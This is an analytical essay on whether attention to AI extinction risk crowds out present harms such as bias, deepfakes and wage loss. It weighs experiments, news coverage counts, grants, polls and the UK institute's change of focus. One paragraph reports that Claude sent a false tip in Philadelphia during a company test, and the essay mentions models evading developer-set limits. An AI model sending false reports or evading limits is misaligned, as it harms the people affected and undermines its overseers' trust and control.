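Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a city builds a program to score young people's risk of committing a crime. The city has 50 facts about each of 5,000 people, and the program goes through all the records 1,000 times, performing about four operations on each fact every time. That comes to a billion (10⁹) operations, which is below the threshold by a factor of 10¹⁷. No plausible adjustment of the threshold would cover the program, because its harm comes from what officials and police do with the scores,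 regardless of the program's size.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point when he vetoed a bill aimed at the largest models and catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues recount that he argued smaller, specialised models could be equally or more disruptive, and that he also worried about the burden on the state's companies. He did sign bills on deepfakes. But the bill he rejected would have introduced mandatory safety testing and legal liability, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. An objection based on smaller models therefore helped defeat a law containing two of the supposedly shared remedies, which suggests that the two concerns can compete in that direction as well.

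Independent auditors with the power to halt deployment could cover both systems, provided either a model's capabilities or its use can trigger an audit. For the city's program, they would compare its predictions with what the young people later did, look at who was on the list and why, and find out what happened to families after the letter arrived. If the program did more harm than good, they could stop the city from using it. For a large model, they would test whether it helped people make weapons or evaded the limits its developer had set, and could block its release.

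Even this would not have prevented the false tip in Philadelphia, which Claude sent during a company test. An auditor who can act only at deployment is too late to stop the damage a system can do while its developers are testing it. For agents, the auditor would also need the power to halt tests on the live internet. The city's program doesn't need this rule, because its list can't frighten families while it stays on an analyst's computer.

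### Limited money, staff and time

Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but say that this "breaks down" when one side treats extinction as categorically more important. They blame a calculation in which even a 1% chance of saving a trillion possible future people counts as saving ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By that measure, wrongful arrests and stolen wages will always matter less. Loi and colleagues also note that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research.

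The criticism is fair when applied to people who reason that way. But many who fear extinction expect it within their own or their children's lifetimes, so their concern doesn't depend on a trillion future people. The $336 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because the position paper does not compare it with spending on present-day harms or show that the donors would otherwise have funded work on bias or wages.

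Brookings argued in 2025 that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks because resources were shrinking. It based this partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim is out of date, since agents now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but the point about resources does not depend on it. Brookings also conceded that work on today's misbehaving models might provide clues to more distant dangers.

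Swoboda and colleagues give the most systematic reply to the distraction claim. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not neutral, but their reasoning is easy to check. They break the claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies frame debate around the future, and draws politicians towards laws about future systems. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They find most of these links unsupported. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom.

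They still concede that there may be some trade-offs. A team worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced material from training data, which a team worried about loss of control might consider useless for its purpose. The audit office in the example above would face the same problem. Both camps could vote for a single law creating it, but few people who know how to investigate a city's youth services also know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so the office would have to decide how many of each kind of expert to hire.

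## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Murgia's impression that people discuss extinction instead of asking whom AI harms now is partly a factual claim, which evidence can support or contradict. But "attention" could mean readers' worry, space on newspaper front pages, foundations' grants or ministers' time. Each has different limits, so talk of extinction could push present harms out of one without affecting the others. Researchers know the most about its effect on readers and the least about its effect on ministers.

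### What headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

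Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. (Only the June study asked all three questions.) The extinction headlines did change minds about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is how those ratings changed:

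| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
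| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few striking results by chance.

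Only one row is consistent with distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated more statements. The effect is most likely small or absent, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than the one in the article's title. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

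Participants could also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Reading five headlines is also different from hearing the same warnings for a year. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably heard those warnings too, which would make any effect harder to detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

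People who want the public to act on extinction risk complain that it attracts too little attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a think tank, concluded that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more readily. If they are right, extinction competes poorly with these subjects for public attention, at least when campaigners raise it.

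### News coverage

Newspapers have to choose which AI risks to cover, and they have not covered extinction very often. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes both the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They found 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI. Half covered what they call societal risks, chiefly economic damage and political deception, a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.2% covered existential risk. An article could count under several headings.

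If each of those 1,180 articles replaced one about a present harm, the loss would be about one article in fourteen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction has taken over the conversation. But extinction got almost as much coverage as the whole category that contains sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and toxic speech, which came to 8.3%. Deception and manipulation, especially in politics, came to 18.5%. These figures fit Murgia's complaint that elections overshadow women in discussion of deepfakes better than they fit her complaint about the far future.

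These counts are rough. Allaham and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the articles, and it put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so their sample probably underrepresents papers like the Financial Times. An average over nearly three years can also hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction got heavy coverage.

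*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports a similar pattern for six countries, but it uses the same news database and model, so it is not an independent check. Among American articles on AI's negative effects, 37% covered socioeconomic or environmental harm and 31% covered deliberate misuse. Only 20% covered failures of AI safety, a category that mixes dangerous capabilities with ordinary malfunctions.

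### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for effects beyond the news. He checked policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and considered whether climate change had drawn attention from older environmental problems. He thought each kind of evidence was weak by itself, but concluded that together they gave some reason to believe that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced the attention or resources given to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite his analysis when they reject the distraction claim, so their conclusion is not independent of his.

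On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. He acknowledged that the Bletchley summit counted against his view, because three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. But he thought the summit was weaker evidence than the order, because an international meeting has good reason to focus on dangers that are necessarily global.

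The search data were harder to interpret, since any big story about AI makes people look up all sorts of AI topics. Grunewald tried to remove that general interest with a statistical model, measuring changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series normally fluctuates. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model works only if nothing besides general interest drives both kinds of search, and a single television interview with Hinton and one of his critics would break that assumption.

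Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time extinction was in the news. This is probably the least informative of his results, because all three had publicly criticised the extinction warnings and reporters needed someone to answer Hinton. The controversy may well have won them an audience, but one more interested in an argument about extinction than in wage theft.

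The grants are better evidence because money is scarce. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute went from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. These figures don't suggest that the field was losing funders. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given if Hinton had stayed at Google and kept quiet. They might have given less, if alarm about extinction made them want to defend work on present harms.

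### Institutions that narrowed their scope

The distraction claim has stronger support when applied to institutions. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported a protest by Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

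Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's 2023 speech, which put bias and misinformation within the institute's remit. Kyle said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He still acknowledged the fear that the models themselves might be dangerous. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey.

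So an institute that owed much of its existence to fear of extreme risks dropped bias as a focus but kept loss of control. This is a strong example for critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Yet the government's stated reasons were national security, crime and economic growth, and the party in power had changed since Bletchley. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the decision as a retreat from safety, which would make it a defeat for people worried about extreme risks too. The institute also gave some present harms more attention by setting up a team on criminal misuse. The team's work includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are closely related to the deepfakes in Murgia's book. Without the alarm of 2023, there might have been no institute to work on bias in the first place.

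Something similar happened a year later, when the world's main scientific review of AI risk, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. According to a footnote, the new scope leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. The report kept a section of about eight pages on loss of control. It also kept several present harms, with about five pages on AI-generated content and crime, including intimate images made without consent, and about five on jobs.

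Bengio and colleagues say they consulted widely and wanted to complement other reviews, particularly that of a new United Nations scientific panel. Whether bias has lost attention depends on how well the panel covers it and whether ministers read the panel's review. The same goes for Kyle's fairness scheme. Dividing the work is sensible if somebody does the other half, but an announcement that somebody will do it is little evidence that it has been done.

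The summits moved away from safety, at least in name. Bletchley hosted an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. In a foreword to Bengio's report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called for fair access to computing power and data. These concerns have little to do with extinction, but they also differ somewhat from Murgia's. Cheaper computing for Kenyan firms would not by itself raise a data labeller's wage in Nairobi. India also had its own reasons for choosing these themes, so the change does not show that talk of extinction had been keeping them off the agenda.

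### When the talk faded and came back

If talk of extinction had been drawing attention away from present harms, attention to those harms should have grown when such talk faded. But that decline is hard to date. The 27-country count stops in October 2024, and the March 2026 claim that such talk had stopped was only an impression. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, names two prominent warnings from 2025 alone: the scenario "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

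Action on present harms was mixed in this quieter period. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against nonconsensual intimate images. But President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had provisions on bias and privacy, and bias disappeared from both the British institute's remit and the international report. Public concern hardly changed. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's question does not separate everyday harms from extinction, so the results cannot show whether people became more worried about one and less worried about the other.

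A defender of the distraction claim can answer that much else changed in those years. Governments wanted growth and feared falling behind China, which could have offset any attention present harms gained as talk of extinction faded. This reply is fair, so the decline in that talk cannot refute the claim. The reply also suggests another explanation for the neglect Murgia describes, since governments focused on growth may have little interest in either extinction or present harms.

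Extinction returned to the news in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, wrote that AI escaping human control was becoming a more pressing concern, and that even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

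Worry about AI's effect on everyday life barely changed. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's March survey, one of five polls that Roser (2026) compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. We would expect this if worry about extinction does not displace worry about everyday harms. But two polls six months apart cannot establish that, because other news could have raised everyday worry by as much as talk of extinction lowered it.

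Roser left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys, because their answers can be badly unrepresentative. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through a service of that kind. This doesn't undermine their comparison between groups, since every group came from the same pool, but their finding that people worry much more about immediate harms than existential ones needs support from better samples. The autumn polls give that finding only a little support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a random-sample survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

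Respondents to that survey could call both goals important. Quinnipiac made its respondents choose, and 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. This does not show that more people worry about present harms, because the first answer also covers someone using AI to design a pandemic. A respondent whose son was on a list like Amsterdam's would have had trouble choosing either answer, since the officials who drew up the list were trying to help.
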